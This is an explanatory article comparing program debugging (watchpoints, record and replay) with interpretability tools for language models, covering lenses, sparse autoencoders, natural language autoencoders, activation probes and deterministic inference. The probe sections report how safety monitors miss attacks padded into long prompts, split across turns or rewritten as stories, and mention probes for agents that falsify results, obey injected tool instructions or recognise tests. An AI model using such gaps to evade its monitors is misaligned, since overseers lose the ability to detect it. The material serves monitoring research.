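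*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and Toni J.B., 2026) also shows that the lens favours directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay much the same across tokens and contexts. A value that matters in only one kind of context may therefore never appear. Even where the lens works well, it labels only a small part of the activation. About 25 words are typically active at once, and together they account for no more than 10% of the activation's variance, a measure of how much the activation differs from one token to the next.

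### When the answer follows the readout

Gurnee and colleagues also changed the values that the J-lens reads, much as `set var` changes a variable in GDB. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", found "spider" in the readout, and swapped it for "ant" in the activations. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

The exchange works on two directions, the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", which form the columns of a matrix *V*:

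```
c     = V⁺ · h                   strengths of "spider" and "ant" in the activation
h_new = h + V · (swapped c − c)  the same activation with the two strengths exchanged
```

The pseudoinverse *V*<sup>+</sup> corrects for the overlap between the two directions, but not for overlap with any other feature. In the earlier example with only A active, it would give strengths of 1 for A and 0 for B, while dot products give 1 and −0.5. The edit changes the activation only along these two directions, so it is narrower than most activation patching, where researchers copy a whole activation from another run.

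On 50 prompts that required an unspoken intermediate step, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Results were weaker in a broader test on countries, months, animals and number words, where the same swap, such as France for China, had to change the answers to different questions about the capital, language and continent. It succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Most failures occurred when the original word appeared only weakly in the readout. The swap did particularly badly on number words, so the model may represent small numbers along directions other than the ones the lens assigns to them.

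The vector for "spider" might already contain some "8", in which case the swap would replace the answer directly. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers at different depths. Swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swaps of the answer, which is consistent with a model that identifies the animal first and then the number of legs.

In another experiment, they found directions for the intermediate concepts without the J-lens, by averaging activations over prompts that imply the same concept. They then split each direction into a part that a few J-lens words could express and a remainder. The J-lens part accounted for 10 to 15% of the variance, yet swapping it changed the answer on 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% when they swapped the remainder. This is the best evidence that the lens finds values the model computes with, because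 the directions came from a different method.

A correct readout may still show a value that the current task doesn't use. When Sonnet 4.5 was given a passage in Spanish, its readout included "Spanish" whatever the researchers asked it to do. After they swapped that value for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. Similarly, changing one copy of a variable in a program doesn't affect a line that reads another copy.

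Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work in a commentary published by Anthropic. Nanda considered the swaps strong evidence that models keep intermediate values in a form many later steps can use. He reproduced some of the results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using a lens averaged over only 25 texts. On some of those prompts, however, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate value. Nanda expects the lens to miss concepts and to show some that aren't there, and considers it more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

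In an independent test on GPT-2, the J-lens predicted the model's next token less well than the logit lens did. The logit lens ranked that token higher at all 11 layers examined in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Averaging over 150 texts instead of 30 made little difference. Gurnee and colleagues themselves report that the J-lens is the worst of the three lenses at predicting Claude's next token, so this result is less damaging than it may seem. The J-lens also did worse at predicting the five tokens after that, which is a bigger problem for a method that averages over later positions. But neither measure tests for unspoken intermediates such as "spider", and models with 124 and 355 million parameters may compute few of them. The logit lens is also known to work unusually well on GPT-2.

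Neuronpedia offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, for people who want to try this on other models. Neuronpedia's developers found that it was easy to overdo a swap in the smaller models, and that editing fewer layers gave better results.

### What sparse autoencoders leave out

A lens can label only what the vocabulary has a word for. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of directions from a large collection of activations. In the common TopK design it computes:

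```
z = the k largest entries of (W_enc · h + b), with all others set to 0
ĥ = W_dec · z + c
```

Training adjusts the matrices and the constants *b* and *c* to bring ĥ, the rebuilt activation, as close as possible to *h*. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is then a feature's direction, and the matching entry of *z* is its strength. Setting the small entries of *z* to zero has the same effect as the threshold in the three-feature example. The features still have no names, so researchers label each one by reading the texts on which it is strongest, or by having a language model read them.

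Developers usually report how much of the activations' variance the sum explains. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a figure of at least 65% for one set of autoencoders that Anthropic trained in 2024 on a middle layer of a Claude model. The survey warns against comparing such figures across studies, because not all of them measure the error in the activations. The GPT-4 experiment mentioned earlier, for instance, measured how much worse the model predicted text when the rebuilt activations replaced the originals.

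Part of the remainder consists of directions that the list could have included. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared general-purpose autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B with ones trained on clinical text. The general-purpose ones missed structure that a linear formula could predict from the activation. The specialised ones left a smaller error, and more of it was nonlinear. If the network stores some information in a nonlinear form, that information will be hard to capture with a longer list of directions.

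A high explained-variance score can also hide a poor reconstruction. Many language models produce massive activations, a few very large values that hardly depend on the text. These can make one direction in the residual stream account for up to 99.9% of the variance, so an autoencoder that reconstructs that direction correctly scores well even if it reconstructs the rest poorly. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

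The same direction makes the list unstable. An autoencoder can build that direction from many combinations of features, so each training run settles on a different set. Delisle and Tan ranked features by importance, measured by how much removing them worsened the model's predictions. On average, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second run that differed only in its random starting point, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

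The proposed remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, 4% to 39.5% of the top 50 features had a match before this change, and 73% to 99.5% had one after it. Over the whole list, though, only 44% to 68% of features recur, whereas a compiler given the same source code and settings normally produces the same symbol table every time.

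### Descriptions in plain English

Lenses and sparse autoencoders both return lists. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) returns several paragraphs of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build one from two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer *V*, receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description of it. The other, the reconstructor *R*, sees only the description and outputs an activation. Training minimises the average squared distance between the original and the copy:

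```
loss = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²
```

Untrained copies write nonsense because they have never received an activation in place of a token. The researchers therefore first train both on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. After this step, the pair explains 30 to 40% of the variance. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to use them better. The finished NLAs explain 60 to 80% of the variance.

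The researchers tried an NLA on a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the line break, before Claude Opus 4.6 had written any of the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. To test this, they replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" in the description. They passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. About half the time the second line ended differently, most often with "mouse" or "house". The NLA that Neuronpedia released for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters handled simple concepts well, but its developers couldn't reproduce the rhyme planning.

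Descriptions can also contain information that the model does not report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Qwen3-8B guess a writer's native language or age group, or the period of an old book. For almost every wording of the question, it did better when given natural language autoencoder (NLA) descriptions of its own activations than when given the text.

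But NLAs also generate false details. Given a text about a historical dynasty, an NLA may name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that the general theme of a description is usually right even when the details are false, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring tokens. The loss doesn't require descriptions to be true or even readable. They stay in ordinary English only because of the NLA's starting point and a penalty for drifting too far from it.

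Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that accurate reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation. A library shelfmark likewise identifies a book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites evidence from a closely related method by Chalnev. That method's descriptions were good enough to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7% of cases, but probes, small classifiers trained directly on activations, classified the same activations better than the text did.

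Training results support the objection. Bazzani and Mossing followed their NLAs through 500 steps of reinforcement learning. Reconstruction kept improving, but after roughly 100 steps the descriptions became worse at revealing a book's period or a plausible method for a maths problem. One explanation is that the verbalizer can score well by repeating the original text, which helps the reconstructor but leaves less room for information the reader didn't already have. Adding a reward for true claims and a penalty for false ones made the descriptions more accurate, but this training had to be brief because longer runs produced vague and evasive text.

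### Checking a readout

Reconstruction is the easiest check to run and the most likely to give false confidence. For a sparse autoencoder, useful measures are the share of variance left unexplained outside the dominant direction and how much worse the model predicts text when the rebuilt activation replaces the original. For a description, a single reconstruction score does not separate true statements from false ones. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead evaluates each claim separately on whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it.

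Intervention is a stronger check if you can predict a specific result from the label. Random damage to the computation might stop the model from answering 8, but it would rarely make the model answer 6. For the same reason, researchers should compare an edit with others of equal size along unrelated directions. A failed edit is weaker evidence, since the model may represent the value without using it for this task, as with the Spanish passage.

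Agreement between two methods is weaker evidence when they have more in common. The logit lens and the J-lens both end with the same matrix *W*<sub>U</sub>, so they can share its biases, and in the last few layers they agree almost by construction. The choice of score matters too. In the GPT-2 test, keeping only the largest 1% of the Jacobian's entries seemed to make the J-lens perform better at 7 of 11 layers. But there were only nine different top words across 60 prompts, all filler such as commas and spaces, which rank well because they are common in any text. The results of a search for particular words also depend on which words are listed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which used the J-lens to look for signs that a model recognised a test, tried several lists of different lengths and chose the layers to read without using the correct answers.

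The most convincing support for a description comes from evidence outside the activations. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. NLA descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native speaker of that language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then searched the training data and found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with replies still in the original language.

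## Watching for a value to appear or change

To set a breakpoint, a programmer has to know where to stop the program, but often knows only that a variable ended up with the wrong value. A watchpoint stops the program when the variable changes, wherever in the code that happens. Suppose GDB has stopped `sample 11 14` at the start of `shell_sort`. If the programmer types `watch a[0]` and then `continue`, the program stops when `a[0]` changes from 11 to 0, which shows the programmer the code that moved the stray 0 to the front.

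GDB's *Watchpoints* describes two ways to watch a value for changes. With a software watchpoint, GDB runs the program one instruction at a time and checks the value after each one. According to GDB's *Setting watchpoints*, this is hundreds of times slower than normal execution. With a hardware watchpoint, the processor does the checking while the program runs at full speed. A 32-bit x86 processor has four debug registers for this, each able to watch up to 4 bytes of memory. When an instruction writes to those bytes, the processor interrupts the program, and GDB reports the watchpoint only if the value has changed.

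This precision comes from the way programs store data. `a[0]` has one address, and its value stays the same until an instruction writes there. Within a thread, only one instruction writes at a time, so GDB can trace any change to a single instruction.

### Watching a whole expression

Some faults don't show up in any one variable. For example, a linked list that should form a circle can break at any of its links. *Transition Watchpoints* (Arya, Denniston and colleagues, 2017) proposed the expression-transition watchpoint, which finds the point where a true-or-false expression, such as "the list is circular", changes value.

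Testing an expression after every instruction would take too long, so the debugger FReD uses binary search. It starts with a moment when the expression was true and a later one when it was false. FReD tests the expression halfway between them, keeps the half that contains a change, and repeats. About 50 tests are enough to search 10<sup>15</sup> instructions, roughly what a 2 GHz processor executes in five days. To do this, FReD must be able to return to an earlier moment and repeat the run exactly.

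In one experiment, a program added 421,576 edges to a graph, and one of them created a forbidden cycle. Checking for a cycle after every edge took 98 seconds, while FReD found the faulty edge in 15. On a graph eight times as large, checking every edge took 1,058 seconds and FReD took 19. FReD also traced a crash in the MySQL database, which occurred about once in 1,000 client connections, to a memory copy that had overwritten a pointer. The search tested the expression 93 times and took just under seven minutes.

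If the expression changes value several times, FReD finds one of the changes, not necessarily the first. The programmer can add conditions to the expression to select a particular one.

### Watching a direction

In a network, the nearest thing to an address is a direction in activation space. To find one, researchers usually train a probe to read one property from an activation. They collect texts with and without the property and adjust a vector *w* and a constant *b* until the two groups get different scores. The watchpoint is then a simple test on the activation *h*<sub>t</sub> at each token:

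```
score_t = w · h_t + b
alarm if score_t > threshold
```

A feature from a sparse autoencoder can replace the probe. In the TopK design, most features are exactly zero at any given token, so it is clear when one appears. But a feature can also drop to zero just because stronger features took its place among the *k* largest.

A value in a transformer can change from layer to layer or from token to token. From layer to layer, the score changes by the dot product of *w* and what the layer adds to the residual stream. This dot product is almost never exactly zero, and adding one feature also shifts the readings of others, as in the example of three features in two neurons. Someone therefore has to choose a threshold *t* and count only larger changes. The change also can't be assigned to a single component, because all the heads in a layer add their outputs together.

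The same direction can also have different meanings at different layers, which is why the J-lens needs a separate matrix for each layer. If the score jumps between layers 10 and 20, the property may have appeared, or the direction may represent something else by layer 20. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave their probe separate weights for every layer of Claude Sonnet 4. The probe missed more harmful exchanges when they used fewer layers.

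Each token has its own residual stream, which later tokens can't alter. A watchpoint across tokens is therefore more like a test on each new entry in a growing list than a watch on one memory cell. Most monitors apply the same test to every token in this way. They don't need FReD's binary search, because a dot product takes little enough compute to run each time.

### How false alarms add up

Since the score always varies, some harmless tokens will exceed the threshold. Suppose this happens at 0.1% of them, independently of one another. For a reply of *n* = 2,000 tokens:

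```
P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)^n = 1 − 0.999^2000 ≈ 0.86
```

So a test that wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless tokens raises a false alarm in 86% of harmless replies. To reduce that to 1% of replies, the test could wrongly flag only about 1 in 200,000 harmless tokens.

But neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so in practice false alarms tend to cluster. If they always came in runs of 20, the rate per token would still be 0.1%, but only about 10% of replies would contain a false alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that, without assuming independence, the rate per reply can be anywhere between *p* and *np*, capped at 1. Here the range is 0.1% to 100%, so the rate per token is a very poor guide to how often a user would see an alarm.

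One remedy is to require several hits in a row. If false hits are independent, requiring two reduces the share of replies with a false alarm from 86% to about 0.2%. If false hits come in runs of 20, requiring two makes almost no difference, because every run meets the requirement.

Another option is to average the scores of neighbouring tokens. Suppose that scores at harmless tokens follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 3.09 then gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per token. The mean of 16 independent scores has a standard deviation of 0.25, so a threshold of 0.77 gives the same rate per 16-token window. If a harmful passage raises the score by 1.5 for 16 tokens, at least one token exceeds 3.09 about 60% of the time, but the mean almost always exceeds 0.77. But a single token with a score of 8, which would easily exceed the single-token threshold,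 adds only 0.5 to the mean. Averaging also helps less when the scores are correlated.

Cunningham and colleagues averaged their probe's scores over 16-token windows during training, because otherwise one stray high score could flag a whole exchange. When running the trained probe, they replaced the window with a moving average, which stores only one number between tokens. With averaging, the probe caught more harmful exchanges at the same false-alarm rate, especially when training also gave most weight to the highest-scoring tokens.

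It is safer to set the threshold by counting replies. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) chose the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of healthy replies in a validation set triggered an alarm. In their data, flagging one token in 10,000 at random would have reached that limit. They also tried requiring 16 or 64 hits in a row. This allowed a lower threshold, so the probes flagged more tokens, but the first alarm came no earlier because the run had to finish first.

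### Very long prompts

The choice between averaging and taking the highest score matters most when the text is long. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and conversations, because training on long prompts cost 22 times as much. The researchers set each threshold on separate data, counting a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times as bad as a missed attack. They then tested the probes on prompts padded with whole code repositories, up to about a million tokens long.

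| How the probe combines tokens | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over the whole prompt | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Sum of 20 separate maximum scores | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Highest weighted mean of 10 tokens | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
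| No probe: Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% |

The probes perform similarly on short prompts. On long ones, the mean misses nearly every attack, because a short request hardly affects an average over hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. Maximum scores produce more false alarms on long prompts, since every extra token is another chance for one. The 10-token mean largely avoids both problems, and it did about as well as Gemini at a tiny fraction of the cost.

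The same probe did worse on other inputs. It raised false alarms on 6.71% of harmless questions about computer security. It missed 26.25% of attacks that developed over several turns, although its training data included such conversations. It also missed 42.46% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories, a form absent from the probe's training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.65% of these, so some of the difficulty comes from the disguise rather than the probe.

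### Ranking well and warning in time

Researchers often summarise a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that produce too many false alarms to be usable. In *AgentDecept* (2026), for example, a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases with false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% with false alarms on 1%. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), the best probe on Llama-3.3-70B caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a classifier.

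AUROC also doesn't measure when the alarm comes, although the purpose of a watchpoint is to catch a change when it happens. De Negri and colleagues studied replies in which a model starts repeating itself and keeps going until the length limit. They sampled ten replies to each of 3,630 prompts from three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and marked the first token of each loop. A rule that triggers only when a reply reaches the limit had an AUROC of about 0.999 on all three models, even though its alarm typically came about 3,000 tokens or more after the loop began.

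Their probes read the model's activations at one layer and had been trained to respond up to 256 tokens before a loop. With the limit of 5% on false alarms, the results varied by model:

| Model | First alarm before the loop | Same figure for random alarms | Median time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 66% | 25% | 172 tokens before |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 34% | 137 tokens before |
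| Mistral-7B | 26% | 17% | 108 tokens after |

On Apertus and Llama, the probes seem to detect a sign of the loop before any repetition is visible. Length may explain some of this, because loops in these models usually start after a healthy reply would have ended, and the probes also flag more tokens in long healthy replies. Early detection also depended on the layer. On Apertus, the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the last 256 tokens before the loop as the probe at the worst layer, although AUROC stayed above 0.96 at every layer.

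### Thresholds on unfamiliar inputs

A watchpoint on `a[0]` works the same way whatever numbers the program sorts, but a probe's threshold depends on the texts researchers used to set it. When De Negri and colleagues tested their probes on programming and medical prompts, which they had kept out of training, false alarms fell below 1%. But the Llama probe gave its first alarm before the loop in only 20% of cases, down from 59%.

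The error can also go the other way. Gao tested whether probes could predict when an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. Thresholds meant to allow false alarms in 10% of cases produced them in 18.7% to 20%. One probe with an AUROC of 0.92 caught none of the 38 positive cases at the threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) likewise found that thresholds did not carry over between datasets. On a new set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful.

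Gao calculates that researchers setting a new threshold need at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is no more than 5%. With 58, a monitor whose true rate was 5% would have about a 5.1% chance of producing no false alarms. One of Gao's four tests had only 23 such cases, so he set no threshold for it.

A second check makes a sensitive threshold more practical. GDB does something similar when it compares the old and new values after the processor interrupts the program. Cunningham and colleagues ran their system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of the traffic using both scores. The larger classifier can reject the probe's false alarms, but it never receives exchanges that the probe misses.

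## Record, replay and backward stepping

A watchpoint catches only changes that happen after the programmer sets it. Usually the programmer notices the wrong value before setting a watchpoint, when the write that caused it is already over. Rerunning the program with a watchpoint set helps only if the fault happens again, and some faults appear once in a thousand runs. A time-travel debugger lets the programmer go backwards through a run that has already happened.

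The website of rr, a time-travel debugger for Linux, gives an example from the Firefox browser. A programmer stops Firefox while it is laying out a page and prints `mRect.width`, which is 12000 and should not be. Two commands find the line responsible:

```
watch -l mRect.width
reverse-cont
```

Firefox runs backwards until the width changes from 12000 to its earlier value, 11220. It stops at the line `mRect = aRect`, which set the wrong width. According to *Debugging Backwards in Time* (Lewis, 2003), the question programmers ask most often is "Who set this variable?"

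### Logging every state

An omniscient debugger records every assignment and function call while the program runs, and the programmer browses the log afterwards. Lewis built one for Java that keeps a list of times and values for each variable. To find a variable's value at a given time, the debugger looks up the latest entry at or before that time. The same entry leads to the line that set the value, so the programmer can find that line with one lookup.

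Recording slows programs down and uses a lot of memory. Each event took Lewis's debugger about 2 microseconds to record, and programs ran between 7 and 300 times slower. Two gigabytes of memory held about 10 million events, enough for 20 seconds of continuous recording. A later Java debugger, TOD, moved the log to a database. *Back to the Future* (Pothier and Tanter, 2009) describes how TOD puts a "why?" link beside each variable that jumps to the assignment that gave the variable its current value. Ten machines could search almost a billion events in a fraction of a second, but the recorded program still ran up to 80 times slower. Pothier (2007) estimates that a busy program generates 500,000 events a second at 140 bytes each, or 70 megabytes a second. Programmers can choose to record only some parts of the program, but they may leave out the part with the defect.

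### Logging only the inputs

A processor that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs will nearly always do the same thing. rr therefore records only the program's external inputs, such as the contents of a file it reads, and the exact moments when the operating system interrupts it. To replay the run, rr executes the program again and supplies the recorded inputs at the same points.

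In *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured the recording overhead of their tool, rr, on five workloads. Recording slowed four of them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. The fifth, a software build that runs many processes in parallel, took 7.9 times as long, partly because rr runs only one thread at a time. The log of a Firefox test grew by 0.8 megabytes a second.

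rr doesn't really run anything backwards. During a replay it saves checkpoints, which are copies of the whole program state. To go back one step, it restores an earlier checkpoint and runs forward until it is one step short of where it was. *MIO* (2025) describes the same method in a debugger that can also explore other possible runs. To find the last write to a variable, the debugger can run forward from a checkpoint with a watchpoint set and keep the last hit before the starting point. Checkpoints that are far apart take less memory but make each backward step slower. In rr, creating one usually takes less than 10 milliseconds.

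An omniscient log is better for questions about a whole run, such as every value a variable ever had, because a replay debugger has to execute the run again to answer them. Replay is better when the programmer wants something the log doesn't contain, but it fails if the second run differs from the first, a problem that logs avoid. *Tracers for debugging and program exploration* (Chiplunkar and Pit-Claudel, 2026) cites a 2025 user study that casts doubt on whether omniscient debuggers make programmers more productive.

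### Both designs in a transformer

An omniscient log of a transformer could keep the residual stream after every layer. For a model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers, at 2 bytes per number, that takes:

```
80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes ≈ 1.3 MB per token
1.3 MB × 10,000 tokens ≈ 13 GB
```

The log needs no timestamps or variable names, because every pass produces the same arrays in the same order. But it leaves out everything inside the heads and MLPs. The table gives the sizes of other possible logs for Llama 3 70B, which has these dimensions.

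| What the log keeps | Per token | For 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The token's number in the vocabulary | 4 bytes | 40 kB |
| Keys and values of every layer | 0.33 MB | 3.3 GB |
| Residual stream after every layer | 1.3 MB | 13 GB |
| Outputs of all MLP neurons | 4.6 MB | 46 GB |
| All attention weights | Up to 102 MB, growing with position | 512 GB |

The first row is enough for a replay. The weights don't change during a run, so the only inputs are the prompt and the random numbers that the software uses to pick tokens. Once the text exists, the random numbers aren't needed either, because the researcher can feed the whole text back in and recompute any activation. The text file is about 300,000 times smaller than the residual-stream log.

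The replay is also faster than the original run. A model generates text one token at a time (decode), but it can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel (prefill). *LLM-42* puts prefill at 10 to 100 times more efficient than decode. So for most purposes it makes sense to keep the text and recompute activations when someone needs them.

### The key-value cache as a checkpoint

A debugger can return to an earlier token without replaying the run from the beginning, because inference software already stores most of the data this requires. In every layer, each attention head computes a key and a value from a token's vector. The key helps set the attention weights of later tokens, and the value is what the head passes on to them. The software keeps both in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token.

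Later tokens can't change earlier ones, so cache entries stay valid. To return to token 500, a researcher drops every entry from token 500 onwards and runs that token again. rr has checkpoints only at certain moments, whereas the cache works as a checkpoint at every token. Several continuations can also share one copy of the entries up to where they diverge.

The cache holds no residual streams. To read layer 40 at token 500, the researcher has to run that token through the first 40 layers again, though this is only part of one pass. If the researcher changes the token or edits one of its activations, the cache entries for all later tokens become invalid. In models with layers that attend only to recent tokens, software may discard those layers' older entries, so a long jump back can require more recomputation.

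### Why temperature zero is not enough

Temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. This removes the random draw, but the scores can still differ between runs.

The reason is rounding. If a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 4 one number at a time, it gets 1000, because 1004 rounds back to 1000 at every step. If it adds them in pairs, (1000 + 4) + (4 + 4) becomes 1000 + 8, which rounds to 1010. Real hardware keeps more digits but has the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different results.

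*CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows how the order of addition can depend on other people's requests. When a request is alone on the GPU, the software may split each of its sums between two cores, which amounts to adding in pairs. With four requests, there is enough work for each core to handle whole sums, adding one number at a time. In the example above, the same request would get 1010 when alone and 1000 in a batch of four.

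A language model server can produce different numbers for the same request because the batch varies, and a user of a public service can neither see nor control the batch. If the server receives exactly the same batch again, it produces exactly the same numbers. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the variation comes from GPU cores finishing in an unpredictable order, because the model's forward pass normally contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first.

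To measure the effect, the lab gave Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, through the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

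Rounding differences between runs grow as a model generates text because each token becomes input for the next. *LLM-42* compared Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the same requests when run one at a time and in shared batches. Usually hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and almost none matched after it. A replay avoids this if it feeds the model the recorded tokens instead of generating new ones, just as rr supplies recorded inputs. The only remaining differences are then rounding differences in the activations.

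### Making runs repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant kernels to remove those as well. A kernel is a GPU program for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. A batch-invariant kernel adds numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

Deterministic inference is slower, because the order of operations that is fastest for one request is not the fastest for a hundred. In the lab's test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard vLLM, 55 with the first deterministic version and 42 with a better attention kernel. The last run took 61.5% longer than standard vLLM, so its throughput was 38% lower. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* mistakenly reports the drop in throughput as 61.5%.

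Both of the main open inference engines now offer this as an option. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a beta mode that users switch on with one setting and that works on NVIDIA, AMD and Intel hardware. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) introduced a similar mode for SGLang, building on the lab's kernels. These modes can slow a busy server. *LLM-42* describes a test with SGLang in which ten ordinary requests shared a batch with one that needed repeatable output, and the whole batch slowed from 931 tokens a second to 415.

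Newer designs try to keep the fast standard kernels. Most of these kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore processes each prompt by itself and pads every decode batch to one fixed size. In a test with 32 requests, one decode step took 19.4 milliseconds with standard kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun. *LLM-42* instead generates text at full speed, then replays it in windows of fixed size. If the two results disagree, it goes back to the last matching token, but more than half of requests need no correction.

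A model that gives the same answer under changing load may still not replay a run exactly. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) also compared the scores a model computed while generating text with the scores it computed when given the same text as a prompt. Researchers who recompute activations from saved text rely on these scores being equal. The table shows how many score vectors matched in every bit.

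| Engine and mode | Model | Different batches | Generated text replayed as a prompt | Cached prefix reused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, default | Llama 3.1 8B | 177 of 296 | 53 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic, Triton attention | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant, FlashAttention 3 | Gemma 3 4B | 193 of 296 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
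| Vosti | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| Vosti | Gemma 3 4B | 296 of 296 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

SGLang's result on Llama depends on the attention kernel, since its deterministic mode matched everywhere with FlashAttention 3. vLLM doesn't list Gemma 3 among its tested models, so Gemma 3's failures there are less surprising. Qin and colleagues designed their engine, Vosti, around a machine-checked proof of determinism. It generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode.

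*DiFR* (2025) points out that batch-invariant kernels give identical results only with the same model, software and type of GPU. Other users' text doesn't normally affect a request, but *DiFR* describes an exception in some mixture-of-experts models. Each expert in these models accepts a limited number of tokens, so other requests in the batch can change which experts process a token. This can change an activation far more than rounding does.

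Rounding differences are usually too small to affect whether a researcher finds a feature, but they limit how small an effect an experiment can detect. Researchers can measure these differences by repeating the replay without any edit, under the same range of conditions as the experiment.

### A vector with many writers

An exact replay of a transformer lets a researcher find the last write to a value, but this is nearly useless. In a program, an assignment replaces the old value, so the last write accounts for all of the current value. A transformer's layers only add to the residual stream, so in a model with 80 layers the final vector is the sum of the original token vector, 80 attention outputs and 80 MLP outputs. Whatever the input, the last write is the last MLP's output, which is only one of those 161 terms.

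It is more useful to ask how much each write contributed along a particular direction. Suppose a probe counts a property as present when its score is above 4, and only four writes affect the score:

| Write | Change in score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Original token vector | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| Attention, layer 12 | +3.0 | 3.2 |
| MLP, layer 20 | +2.5 | 5.7 |
| MLP, layer 31 | −0.7 | 5.0 |

A watchpoint would stop at layer 20, where the score passes 4, although layer 12 contributed more. The last write lowered the score. Removing either of the two large contributions would leave the total below 4, so neither layer alone accounts for the result.

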